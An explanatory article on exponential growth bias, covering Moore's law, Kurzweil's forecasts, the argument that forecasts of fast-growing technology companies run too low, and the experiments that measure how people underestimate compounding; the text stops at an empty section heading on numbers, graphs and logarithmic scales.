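# Misjudging exponential growth in technology, and forecasts of fast-growing companies

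## Exponential growth, Moore's law and the argument about fast-growing companies

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, and bacteria in a flask and infections early in an epidemic do so for a while. A few technologies, most famously computer chips, have improved exponentially for decades. Experiments have found that people who try to continue an exponential series usually guess too low, a tendency researchers call exponential growth bias. The argument about fast-growing companies is that if people misjudge compounding, their forecasts for fast-improving technologies, and for the companies that sell them, should also be too low. The opposite mistake, over-extrapolation, is expecting recent fast growth to last longer, or stay faster, than it does.

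### The arithmetic of doubling

The growth factor is the number by which the quantity is multiplied in one period. If a company's sales triple in a year, their yearly growth factor is 3. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If the yearly growth factor is g, the doubling time in years is log 2 divided by log g, and a quantity that starts at x is x × gᵗ after t years.

Something that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year, because its yearly growth factor multiplied by itself must equal 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. Growth of 50% a year would more than double it in two years, since 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. In ten years it doubles five times, which makes it 32 times as large.

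Suppose a forecaster takes the first year's gain, which is 41% of the starting amount, and adds it ten times. The result is about 5 times the starting amount instead of 32 times. This mistake, adding the same amount each period instead of multiplying by the same factor, is called linearisation.

| Years from the start | Doubling every two years | Adding the first year's gain every year |
|---|---|---|
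| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 32 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 9.3 |

For the first couple of years the two columns hardly differ, so someone who projects growth in a straight line gets little early warning of the mistake. By year ten the forecast falls short of the true figure by five-sixths, and by year twenty by nearly all of it.

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage in each period, however small, though people often use the word to mean "fast". A population that grows 1% a year is growing exponentially, even though it takes about 70 years to double. A shop chain that opens a thousand branches every year is growing quickly but linearly.

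The complaint that people have no feel for exponential growth is older than the computer industry's version of it. The physicist Albert Bartlett made it for decades, using a story about bacteria that double every minute and fill their bottle at noon. In Toback's retelling in *The AI Bottle* (2026), the bottle still looks 97% empty at five minutes to noon. The bacteria are then five doublings from filling the bottle, so they take up one thirty-second of it, or about 3%.

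On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks almost flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps up the axis stand for equal factors (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so exponential growth appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a larger growth factor, and the line bends if the growth rate falls. The famous graph of Moore's law uses a logarithmic axis, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out, and it began with only a handful of data points.

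### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore drew that graph in 1965 as head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a few years before co-founding Intel. It was about the cost of components. If a manufacturer puts more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one piece of silicon, the cost of the chip and its package is spread over more of them, and each gets cheaper. But more complicated chips fail more often in manufacture, and past some point the failures add more to the cost than the extra components save. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components per chip.

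Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The evidence was thin, since according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, Moore drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason why it should not hold for at least ten years.

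Ten years later, Moore (1975) found in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the yearly doubling had more or less held. Growth since 1959 came to about 65,000-fold. Chips had become some 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together give a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly designs that wasted less of the surface. He thought chips could still get larger and lines finer, but that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Over ten years, that would reduce growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

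The revision predicted the new slope correctly but got the date wrong. In a conference speech, *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) said that the slowdown had come almost at once, because the type of memory chip behind the more hopeful timing never worked out. Ilkka Tuomi doubts even the original fit, pointing out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the 1975 data point was a memory chip of 16,384 bits, which Moore plotted at about 32,000 components and then treated in the calculation as if it had 64,000. The later record is clearer. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* reports that average transistor counts per microprocessor rose from 2,308 in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling time of 2.03 years.

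All of this concerns components per chip, but people soon applied the name "Moore's law" to other things. According to Tuomi, writers in the 1980s described the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. At the start of the 1990s they described it as a doubling of processor power every 18 months, and later that decade as a doubling of the computing power available at a fixed price. Moore told the 2003 audience, "I never said 18 months", and credited the figure to an Intel colleague who had been calculating processor performance.

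The distinction matters because the different measures don't always move together. Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster. Then heat limited further gains in speed. Transistor counts kept climbing while growth in raw computing power slowed, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future*. Much of the improvement in recent AI chips has come from other sources, such as more efficient ways of representing numbers. A claim that Moore's law is alive or dead may therefore be right about one measure and wrong about another, so a forecast of "computing" has to specify the measure.

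An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, as the total number of cases does in an epidemic. Early on, a forecaster may not be able to tell from the data whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve.

### Kurzweil's "intuitive linear view"

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extended Bartlett's complaint about arithmetic to technology forecasts. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that most long-range forecasts "dramatically underestimate the power of future technology" because forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view of progress, while history supports an exponential one. He argued that people take the linear view because they get used to the pace they are living through, and because any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so recent experience seems to confirm that the pace is steady. As a result,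 in his account, even sophisticated commentators assume that today's rate of change will continue for the next ten or hundred years.

Kurzweil gives the example of a Nobel laureate who told a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted this as an estimate of the work involved at the current rate of progress, but held that the rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take 25 calendar years. His claim is much looser than Moore's because "progress", unlike the number of components on a chip, has no agreed unit. An anecdote about one panellist also does not measure how people in general extend a series.

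Kurzweil did have data for computing itself. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time fell from three years in the period before 1950 to about one year by 2000. This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth factor itself keeps rising. The argument about companies requires only a constant growth factor.

Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law follows an S-curve, and he expected it to end by 2019 at the latest. But he counted chips as only the fifth technology to advance computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each time one levelled off, another replaced it. On this view, a forecaster can correctly predict the limit of one technology and still be badly wrong about the thing people use it for.

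The essay opens with a joking promise that the reader will get $40 trillion for understanding it, and Kurzweil explains the figure near the end. He argues that share prices depend on expectations of future growth, and that investors expect this growth to be linear. If they expected exponential growth instead, "current stock prices should triple". The stock markets were then worth about $20 trillion, so this would create $40 trillion of new wealth. Kurzweil expected investors to adopt this view gradually, over several years.

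Fixmer (2002), in *Internet Insight*, also described Moore's law as "widely accepted as a prescription for uninterrupted market growth" on Wall Street, and defined it as a doubling of computer power. People now make a similar argument about AI. PPC Land reported that in September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared talk of an AI bubble to the early weeks of Covid-19, when commentators kept playing down the pandemic even though the trend already showed its scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the biggest surprise of the previous three years was how little the public recognised where the exponential stood. Others think people expect too much of these companies. When Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.5 to $2 trillion that autumn, Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises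 of a $2 Trillion IPO*, granted that its revenue growth was explosive but still thought the price looked "bubbly".

### The argument in four steps

Kurzweil's passage on share prices runs several claims together. Pulled apart, the argument looks like this:

1. People underestimate compounding.
2. Many technology trends stay exponential over the period of the forecast.
3. The revenue and value of some companies follow such a trend.
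4. So forecasts of those companies are too low.

Each premise could be false while the others are true, and different evidence bears on each.

Experiments could refute premise 1 by finding that people who extend a compounding series get it right on average, or guess too high. The argument would be weakened nearly as much if the bias appeared in laboratory volunteers but not in professional forecasters, or disappeared once a spreadsheet did the multiplying. An analyst who types 41% into a growth column gets the 32-fold answer without having to estimate it. The argument therefore requires the bias to persist among the people who actually forecast companies, even when they use their usual tools.

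Premise 2 is about a limited period, so the fact that nothing grows forever does not refute it. Moore said in 2003 that growth in his own industry could not last forever, and told the engineers in the room that their job was to delay "forever". *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post about AI forecasts, makes the related point that a trend that must eventually level off need not do so just when someone analyses it. It would count against the premise if technology trends had usually slowed within the five or ten years that forecasts cover.

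If the quantity that doubles every two years stops growing after five years, it stands at 5.7 times its starting value after ten. A forecaster who compounds correctly for the full ten years predicts 32. One who linearises, adding the first year's increase again each year, predicts 5.1, which is very nearly right even though the method is wrong. So a forecaster with the bias can be more accurate than one without it, and showing that people are poor at compounding does not by itself show that their forecasts are too low.

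Premise 3 fails if a technology can improve enormously while the sales of the firms behind it grow much less. According to figures in Moore's speech, the number of transistors that the chip industry shipped each year rose about 300 million-fold over 35 years, while its revenue rose 80-fold. Both grew exponentially, but shipments grew roughly 80% a year and revenue 14%. The average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar, so most of the improvement went to customers as cheaper electronics. Even 14% growth could not continue indefinitely. When Moore extended the lines for industry revenue and world output, they crossed in 2017, when chips would have been the entire economy. These figures are for the whole industry, and a single company can grow faster than its industry by taking business from rivals. Defending the premise therefore requires showing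 which companies keep the gains and for how long.

The word "value" in premise 3 adds a further condition, because a share price already reflects a forecast. If buyers paid a price that assumed revenue would grow tenfold and it grows fivefold, they may lose money despite the company's remarkable growth. Evidence that prices already allow for the growth, or for more growth than occurs, would refute the part of the premise that matters to investors, but not the part about revenue.

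One can also test the conclusion directly by comparing old forecasts of fast-growing companies with the actual results. If the forecasts were mostly too high, either a premise is false or some other error outweighs the bias. If they were mostly too low, the argument gains some support, but less than it might seem, because an analyst who compounds growth correctly may still forecast low out of caution.

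A company also can't safely correct for the supposed bias by assuming the trend will hold. Amodei described the difficulty in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion, so two more such years would take it to $1 trillion. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company has to commit the money beforehand. Amodei said that if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Revenue would fall short by about that much, reaching $810 billion, if it grew ninefold a year instead of tenfold.

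## What exponential growth bias is and how experiments measure it

Psychologists have studied exponential growth bias since the 1970s, mostly by showing people a growing quantity and asking them to estimate a later value. Economists became interested because savings and debts compound. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines the bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions". But in some experiments people's estimates have been lower than a straight-line projection, so linearisation can't be the whole explanation.

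### The pollution index

In the best-known experiment, published in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be after another five. They put the correct answer at 25,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants answered less than half of the correct value, and two-thirds answered less than a tenth of it, or below 2,500. If the index had kept rising by 93 a year, as it did in the last year shown, it would have reached 613.

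During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists cited this experiment as evidence that people cannot understand exponential growth. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) argued that the experiment was flawed. The five numbers are the first five powers of e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers. The tenth power of e is 22,026, so the "correct" answer of 25,000 was too high. Hamann's more serious objection is that nothing in the experiment indicated to participants that the growth was exponential.

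The arithmetic slip makes little difference. With the right answer, the halfway mark moves from 12,500 to 11,013 and the one-tenth mark from 2,500 to 2,203, so the percentages would change much only if many answers fell between the old and new marks. Wagenaar corrected the figure two years later in a paper with Timmers, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, which printed the same series with 22,026 as the best prediction.

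The missing rule is a bigger problem, because many rules fit five numbers. After rounding, these five don't even grow by a constant factor, since the yearly ratios are roughly 2.3, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7. The psychologist Gregory Jones made the same objection in 1979 and repeated it in *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984), arguing that no way of continuing a series is "correct" unless the participants know what rule generated it.

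The target depends on the rule used to extend the numbers. The simplest polynomial (a sum of multiples of time, time squared and so on) that passes through all five numbers reaches 4,353 after five more years, a fifth of the exponential answer. Two-thirds of the participants still answered below 4,353. But someone who expected pollution to follow an S-curve could defend much lower answers.

The experiment showed that people continue a rapidly accelerating series with far smaller numbers than a constant growth factor would give. Hamann is right, though, that it did not show an error in compounding, because the participants never received a growth rate to compound.

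### Experiments that state the rate

In 1983 Gideon Keren ran experiments that avoided the objection. Jones describes one version, in which Canadian participants saw the price of an object over four years: $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00. Keren told them that inflation had been 70% a year and asked for the price in another 13 years at the same rate. The correct answer is $2,971. The median answer was $20.70, less than 1% of that.

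The median answer is too low even for someone who extrapolates linearly. Inflation of 70% on $3.00 is $2.10, and adding that thirteen times gives $30.30. The median is closer to $19.12, the result of adding the last price rise on the list, $1.24, thirteen times. People may therefore have worked from the prices and made little use of the 70%, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Keren found smaller errors among Israelis, who had recently lived through high inflation.

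*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* avoided the problem in another way, by asking participants to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. An expected slowdown cannot explain this, because the days had already passed. But poor memory for the news could explain part of it, and the task did not require participants to calculate compound growth.

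Together, these experiments support the first premise of the argument about companies better than the pollution experiment does alone. Keren's result is the most direct evidence because the participants knew the growth rate and knew it would continue. But it comes from an extreme case, since few companies grow 70% a year for 13 years, and errors have a long time to build up in a forecast that far ahead.

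### Duckweed, and the effect of more data

In *The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported three experiments that presented growth as duckweed spreading over a pond instead of as large numbers, which might be hard to judge in their own right. People still underestimated the growth. They also extrapolated worse when they had more observations, the opposite of what one would expect if their errors came from a lack of information.

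In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers found the same thing with numbers when they tested 128 psychology students. All the students saw the same stretch of growth, for instance from 3 to 148, but some saw it as three points (3, 20, 148), others as five, and others as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They had 20 seconds per problem to estimate what value the process would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited".

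An exponential curve through these points reaches about 8,100 where the researchers scored the answers. The lines they fitted to the students' answers imply typical forecasts of about 780 from three points, 440 from five and 320 from seven. Across all the series, the forecasts of the three-point and seven-point groups differed by about a factor of three.

Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values. With more points on the same curve, each difference is smaller, so the growth looks weaker. Jones's rival theory, that people fit the simplest polynomial to what they see, implies the reverse. A polynomial through more points of an exponential curve bends upwards more sharply, so forecasts should have risen from 737 to 2,625 to 4,035. Only the three-point answers were compatible with Jones's theory.

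The theory did better on Keren's data. For the inflation problem, Jones calculated that the best-fitting quadratic, a curve with no power of time higher than its square, gives $55.40, which is much nearer to the median answer than $2,971 is. More recent support comes from *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), in which 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias but underestimated noisy exponential curves, perhaps because they sometimes mistook them for quadratic ones.

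Researchers therefore agree much more about the direction of the error than about how people arrive at it. The explanations hardly differ for a forecast of the next year or two, but they diverge over long horizons, as do the formulas researchers use to summarise the bias.

### Three formulas for the bias

Each formula replaces gᵗ, the correct multiple after t periods at a growth factor of g, with the multiple that a biased person expects.

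Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed that people correctly multiply by the same factor each period but use the wrong factor, α × gᵝ instead of the true growth factor g. In this model, they expect growth by a factor of (α × gᵝ)ᵗ after t periods. The parameter β is the share of the growth that a person perceives, and α represents a general willingness to give large answers, regardless of the growth. A person with α = 1 and β = 1 is accurate. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, β was about 0.20 for most people when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs, while α was usually 1 or slightly higher.

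With β = 0.2 and α = 1, someone looking at the pollution index behaves as if it grew 22% a year, when it grew 172%. If a quantity doubles every two years, the same person expects it to double once in ten years instead of five times, and so predicts that it will grow 2-fold instead of 32-fold.

A slightly higher α raises the prediction a good deal because α applies in every period. At α = 1.1, the prediction after ten years is 5.2. Some later papers write the formula with α outside the power, so that it applies only once, which gives 2.2. But the original form oddly implies that a person with an α of 1.1 would expect growth of 10% a year in a series that is not growing, and would overestimate anything that grows by less than about 13% a year. Wagenaar and Sagaria's series grew much faster than that, so the formula may not apply to slow growth.

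Stango and Zinman use the special case in which α is 1. A person then expects gᵝᵗ, as if only a fraction β of the time would pass. If β is 0.5, the person expects ten years to bring the growth that five years actually bring. For something that doubles every two years, that is growth by a factor of 5.7.

The third formula comes from the economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. It has a single measure of accuracy, A (their own symbol is α, but it has nothing to do with Wagenaar and Sagaria's). If a quantity grows at a constant rate i per period, a person expects it to reach

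(1 + A × i)ᵗ + (1 − A) × i × t

times its starting value. It is as if the growth went into two accounts. The first compounds, but at only a share A of the true rate. The second receives the rest of the rate as simple interest, the same amount each period. At A = 0 nothing compounds and the person linearises completely. At A = 1 the second account gets nothing and the answer is correct.

For a quantity that doubles every two years (i = 41.4%), the prediction after ten years ranges from 5.1 at A = 0 to 32 at A = 1. At A = 0.53, the median that Levy and Tasoff found in the United States, it is 9.2. This is much lower than the weighted average of the linear and exponential answers, about 19, because the compounding part of the formula grows at a reduced rate, and the effect of that reduction compounds too.

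| Formula | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct growth | 1.4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, β = 0.2, α = 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 27 |
| Stango and Zinman, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Levy and Tasoff, A = 0 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| Levy and Tasoff, A = 0.53 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 57 |

After ten years, three of the four biased forecasts are between 5 and 6, so you couldn't tell from a single answer of that size which formula describes a person best. The one-year column is more useful because people underestimate growth from the start under the first two formulas, but always get the first period right under Levy and Tasoff's, since there is nothing yet to compound.

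Levy and Tasoff tested this by asking participants what $100 becomes after one period at 4%. Three-quarters correctly answered $104, which counts against the older formula. But when Wagenaar's participants extended a series one year at a time, they used the same low multiplier at every step, including the first.

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Wagenaar's participants had to work out the growth rate from a list of numbers, while Levy and Tasoff's participants knew it. People can misjudge the rate, or fail to compound a rate they know. Someone who looks at a chart of a company's revenue can make both errors. Someone who reads in the company's accounts that revenue grew 40% can make only the second, and only when forecasting more than one year ahead, because a one-year forecast requires no compounding.

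Experiments with falling series give another reason to doubt that linearisation explains everything. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students exponentially decreasing numbers and asked for a later value. If 8,103 falls to 2,981, then 1,097, then 403, a straight line through the last two goes below zero at the next step. Anyone who linearised would therefore have predicted too steep a fall, but the students mostly predicted one that was too shallow. They still did much better than people do with rising series, and the best quarter were about right.

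### Why the horizon and the period matter

Linearisation causes no error in the first period, so its effect depends on how many periods a forecast covers, and therefore on what the forecaster treats as a period. For example, a company whose revenue triples every year grows 200% a year, or about 9.6% a month. Someone who linearises the yearly growth adds twice the starting revenue each year, while someone who linearises the monthly growth adds 9.6% of the starting revenue each month.

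| Years ahead | Correct multiple | Linearising yearly growth | Linearising monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 11 | 6.8 |

The person who thinks in years and the one who thinks in months both believe they have carried the current growth forward. After one year, the first person's estimate is exactly right, while the second's is more than a quarter too low. After three years, the true value is almost four times the first estimate and six times the second.

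The same effect occurs with a quantity that doubles every two years. Linearising over ten years gives a growth factor of 4.5 from the monthly growth, 5.1 from the yearly growth, 6 from the two-yearly growth and 10.3 from the five-yearly growth. Someone who knows the growth factor for the whole decade gets the correct answer, 32, because there is only one period.

Levy and Tasoff point out that lenders and banks have reasons to consider this bias when choosing the period over which they quote a rate. The market leader among British payday lenders advertised its loans at "1 percent per day". Over a year, a debt grows to 4.65 times its original size if 1% of the original amount is added each day, and to about 38 times if the interest compounds. Banks can make savings look more attractive by quoting the return over a long period, and some advertise 30% over five years, which is the same as 5.4%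 a year.

A person could avoid the error by working one period at a time and starting each step from the latest total. Levy and Tasoff tested whether people would do this with a question in which one asset grew for ten periods and another grew at the same rate for nine. Participants had to find the starting amount that would make the two end up equal. The nine shared periods cancel out, so only the extra one matters. Only 19% answered correctly, and 67% erred in the direction that the bias predicts. Company forecasts made in a spreadsheet, by contrast, usually go year by year.

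Linearisation can also make a forecast too high when a company's growth is uneven. If revenue rises by 50% one year and falls by a third the next, it is back where it started. A person who adds the percentages expects a gain of about 17%. In one of Levy and Tasoff's questions, an asset alternated between growth and decline and ended at its original value. Of the participants, 58% thought its value would rise and 22% thought it would fall.

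### How common the bias is

Many of the early experiments used students, who answered within seconds. Levy and Tasoff instead recruited adults from a panel designed to represent the United States. They invited 990 people, and 569 took part online, with a week to finish. Participants earned $5 for completing the experiment and up to 80 cents more for each accurate answer. Levy and Tasoff neither encouraged nor discouraged calculators, and participants could ask friends for help. These conditions are closer to those of ordinary financial decisions than a 20-second guess is.

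For each person, Levy and Tasoff found the value of A that best matched ten answers. Of the 561 people with an estimate, 33% had an A of zero, meaning that complete linearisation best fitted their answers. Only 4% were fully accurate. The median A was 0.53 and the mean 0.60, although the paper's introduction gives the median as 0.6.

These figures are imprecise. Levy and Tasoff estimated A again from a second set of questions, and in the group whose questions had not changed, 62% of those who had first scored exactly zero did so again. The rest scored differently, so saying that a third of Americans are fully biased treats a noisy score as a fixed trait. The evidence for the bias itself is stronger, because purely random errors would have fallen on both sides of the right answer, and these fell mostly on the side that the bias predicts.

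Accuracy had no clear relation to education, age, race or sex. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median A of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for those who did not. The calculator users may have been better at such problems to begin with, so the difference does not measure how much a calculator would help everyone else. Still, it suggests that results for unaided adults may not apply to professional forecasters.

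The size of the error depends on the growth rate. At 5% per period for 20 periods, a fully biased person, who treats the growth as linear, underestimates the final value by about 25%. That error is serious for a pension but small compared with those in the table for tripling revenue, where the same person misses three-quarters of the total after only three years.

### Borrowing and saving

If the bias affects real decisions, people who have more of it should make different ones. Levy and Tasoff apply this to saving. At 9% interest, $100 becomes $237 in ten years, but a fully biased person expects $190, so they underestimate the benefit of saving. They also overestimate what future income is worth today, which makes them feel richer than they are and encourages them to spend now. But the bias can also increase saving, because someone who thinks savings grow slowly might save more to reach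 a target.

Less biased participants had more money. Levy and Tasoff had financial records for 296 people, who were older and better educated than the other participants. After adjusting for income, age, education, sex and household size, they found that someone with no bias had 55% to 90% more in investible assets than someone fully biased, depending on how they weighted the sample.

Stango and Zinman had earlier found a similar pattern in much larger household surveys, the Surveys of Consumer Finances from 1977 and 1983. More biased households borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter-term loans. They also used more financial advice and benefited more from it. The differences remained after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics, and they found little sign that their measure just reflected general financial knowledge.

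Their measure was indirect, though. The surveys asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought something for $1,000 and paid in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. According to Levy and Tasoff, 98% of respondents put the rate too low. If someone answered $1,200, the $200 of interest would look like 20%, but the actual yearly rate would be about 35% because the borrower owes less each month. Most of that mistake comes from overlooking the shrinking debt, and would occur even if interest never compounded. Levy and Tasoff add that respondents weren't paid for accuracy, that their answers may have reflected what they thought loans usually cost, and that the surveys included only one question of this kind.

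Neither set of correlations can show that the bias caused people to save less. Someone with money to invest has more practice with compound interest, so wealth could improve accuracy. Something the surveys did not record, such as patience or an interest in money, could also lead to both wealth and accuracy. Levy and Tasoff warn that their result does not identify a cause. These decisions all concern interest rates, which for savings are usually in single digits, so the correlations provide no direct evidence about forecasts of technologies or companies.

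The evidence that lenders respond to the bias is somewhat better. In a later paper, Stango and Zinman used differences in how strictly American regulators enforced a law requiring lenders to disclose the yearly interest rate on a loan. Without that disclosure, borrowers had to work out the rate from the payments. Where enforcement was strong, the most and least biased borrowers paid more similar rates. The result held even when they compared loans to the same household from lenders under different enforcement, so it can't be due only to biased households being poorer or riskier.

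## How expertise, awareness and presentation change the bias

People who forecast companies for a living have several advantages over the volunteers in most of these experiments. They know how compounding works, they have probably heard that people underestimate it, and they use spreadsheets for the arithmetic. Few researchers have tested such forecasters directly, but experiments with students and online volunteers give some idea of how much each advantage helps. The size of the error also depends heavily on how the growth is presented.

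### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report an experiment they ran in late March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops. They told 227 Swiss university students, none of them in mathematics, physics or similar subjects, that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease. The students estimated, without a calculator, how many cases it would have in 30 days. One group saw the growth as a daily percentage, and the other saw it as a doubling time that was equivalent apart from rounding.

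| | Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 1,000,000 | about 13,000 |
| Median answer from the growth rate | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Median answer from the doubling time | 256,000 | 15,000 |
| Too low, from the growth rate | 90% | 65% |
| Too low, from the doubling time | 67% | 41% |

With fast growth, the median answer in the growth-rate group was the number of cases the country would reach after about 12 days, not 30. The median in the doubling-time group was 17 times higher, but still only a quarter of the correct number. With slow growth, the doubling-time group's answers were close to correct and, if anything, slightly high.

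Adding a fixed amount over longer periods can't explain this improvement. Adding 26% of the original number every day gives about 8,600 cases, and adding the whole original number every three days gives about 10,700, which is hardly better. Many students who saw a doubling time seem to have doubled the number repeatedly. The median answer of 256,000 is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times, although 30 days contain ten doublings. Few people can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their heads, so the experiment partly measured the difficulty of the mental arithmetic.

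Schonger and Sele suggest converting growth rates into doubling times with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. For growth of 9% a day, the rule correctly gives 8 days. But it is inaccurate for the fastest-growing companies. If revenue grows 200% a year, the rule gives a doubling time of about four months instead of seven and a half.

They also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 985,000, but the median answer was 8,600 when the question gave growth rates and 82,000 when it gave doubling times. Most of the students who saw this question first gave a number smaller than the difference between the estimates they later made for fast and slow growth. Comparing growth scenarios for a company poses a similar problem. Over ten years, a company growing 30% a year becomes 14 times as large,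 while one growing 40% a year becomes 29 times as large.

### Asking when instead of how much

The 227 students were among 459 in an experiment that Schonger and Sele (2020) describe in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. The other students estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. With fast growth, the median answer was the correct one, 30 days, whether students saw a growth rate or a doubling time. With slow growth, the correct answer was 80 days, and the median was 90 days among students who saw the growth rate and 80 among those who saw the doubling time.

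An error looks smaller when it is expressed as a date than as a quantity. If cases double every three days, someone who predicts the millionth case three days too late is also predicting only half a million cases on the day there are actually a million. But the share of students who erred in the direction of the bias fell too, from 90% to 42% among those who saw the fast growth as a rate and from 67% to 21% among those who saw it as a doubling time. With slow growth, the share fell by only 11 to 13 percentage points. Thirty days is also a natural guess for someone with no idea, so the result for fast growth may overstate the improvement.

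Timmers and Wagenaar found something similar in 1977, when they asked students what year a falling series would reach a certain level. The right answer was always 1980, and at least three-quarters of the students were no more than two years late. It may therefore be easier to judge when a company's revenue will pass $100 billion than what its revenue will be in 2030, although neither experiment involved companies.

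### Knowing about the bias

At the end of the Swiss experiment, the students saw the fast-growth question again and said how they thought most of the others had answered it. Among those who had estimated numbers of cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that most answers were too low. They were right, but most of them had also given answers that were too low.

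The students who had estimated dates were less accurate about their peers. Two-thirds thought most of their peers' answers were too late, when well under half were. So these students knew that people underestimate exponential growth, but not in which situations. Since the question about peers came last, the experiment can't show whether a reminder beforehand would have improved the students' own answers.

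People also seem to overestimate how good they are at these problems. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which students at the Claremont Colleges in California answered 32 questions about growing assets, with up to $25 for an accurate answer to one of them, chosen at random. Before answering for money, the students said how much they would pay to receive the correct answer. Those who worked without help would have earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70. By this measure 86% were overconfident. The students with the most bias tended to be the most overconfident, and those who had taken advanced mathematics courses were less overconfident.

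A low offer might also come from confusion about the bidding, even though everyone had to pass a comprehension test. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) asked about confidence more directly in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They gave 76 business students at a German university 14 questions on household finance and, after each one, asked how likely their answer was to be within 10% of the correct value. The students' average estimate was 37%, but only 8% of their answers were that close.

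These students had covered compound interest extensively in their first year and had near-perfect scores on a test of financial literacy. When they had to estimate a future value without a calculator, their median answer was still 54% too low.

### Calculators and spreadsheets

The German students then answered the same questions with a pocket calculator. On the simplest ones, such as the future value of a single investment, the share of answers within 10% of the correct value rose from 11% to 89%. On the hardest, such as the value of a savings plan with a contribution every year, it rose only from 2% to 10%. The students didn't anticipate this difference, offering between €8 and €9 for the calculator at every level of difficulty. It raised their earnings by €8.23 on the simplest questions but only €1.62 on the hardest. Even with the calculator, they gave themselves a 59% chance of being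 right on the hardest questions.

In California, a spreadsheet made almost no difference to students' earnings. The 36 students who had one would have earned $11.47 on average, 14 cents more than those without. Yet on nearly half of the questions, students had offered as much for the spreadsheet as for the correct answer. Levy and Tasoff treat this as a secondary result because the spreadsheet was custom-made and nobody had seen it before bidding. The comparison is also imprecise, and the true benefit could have been around $2.

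The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 8 of the 32 Californian questions were about a single sum growing at a constant rate. The others involved regular contributions, two assets growing at different rates, or a rate that changed every period. These resemble the harder German questions, on which a calculator helped less. Someone using a tool still has to know what to calculate. Projecting a company's revenue at 40% a year is a simple case, so a spreadsheet should remove most of the error.

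### Numbers, graphs and logarithmic scales

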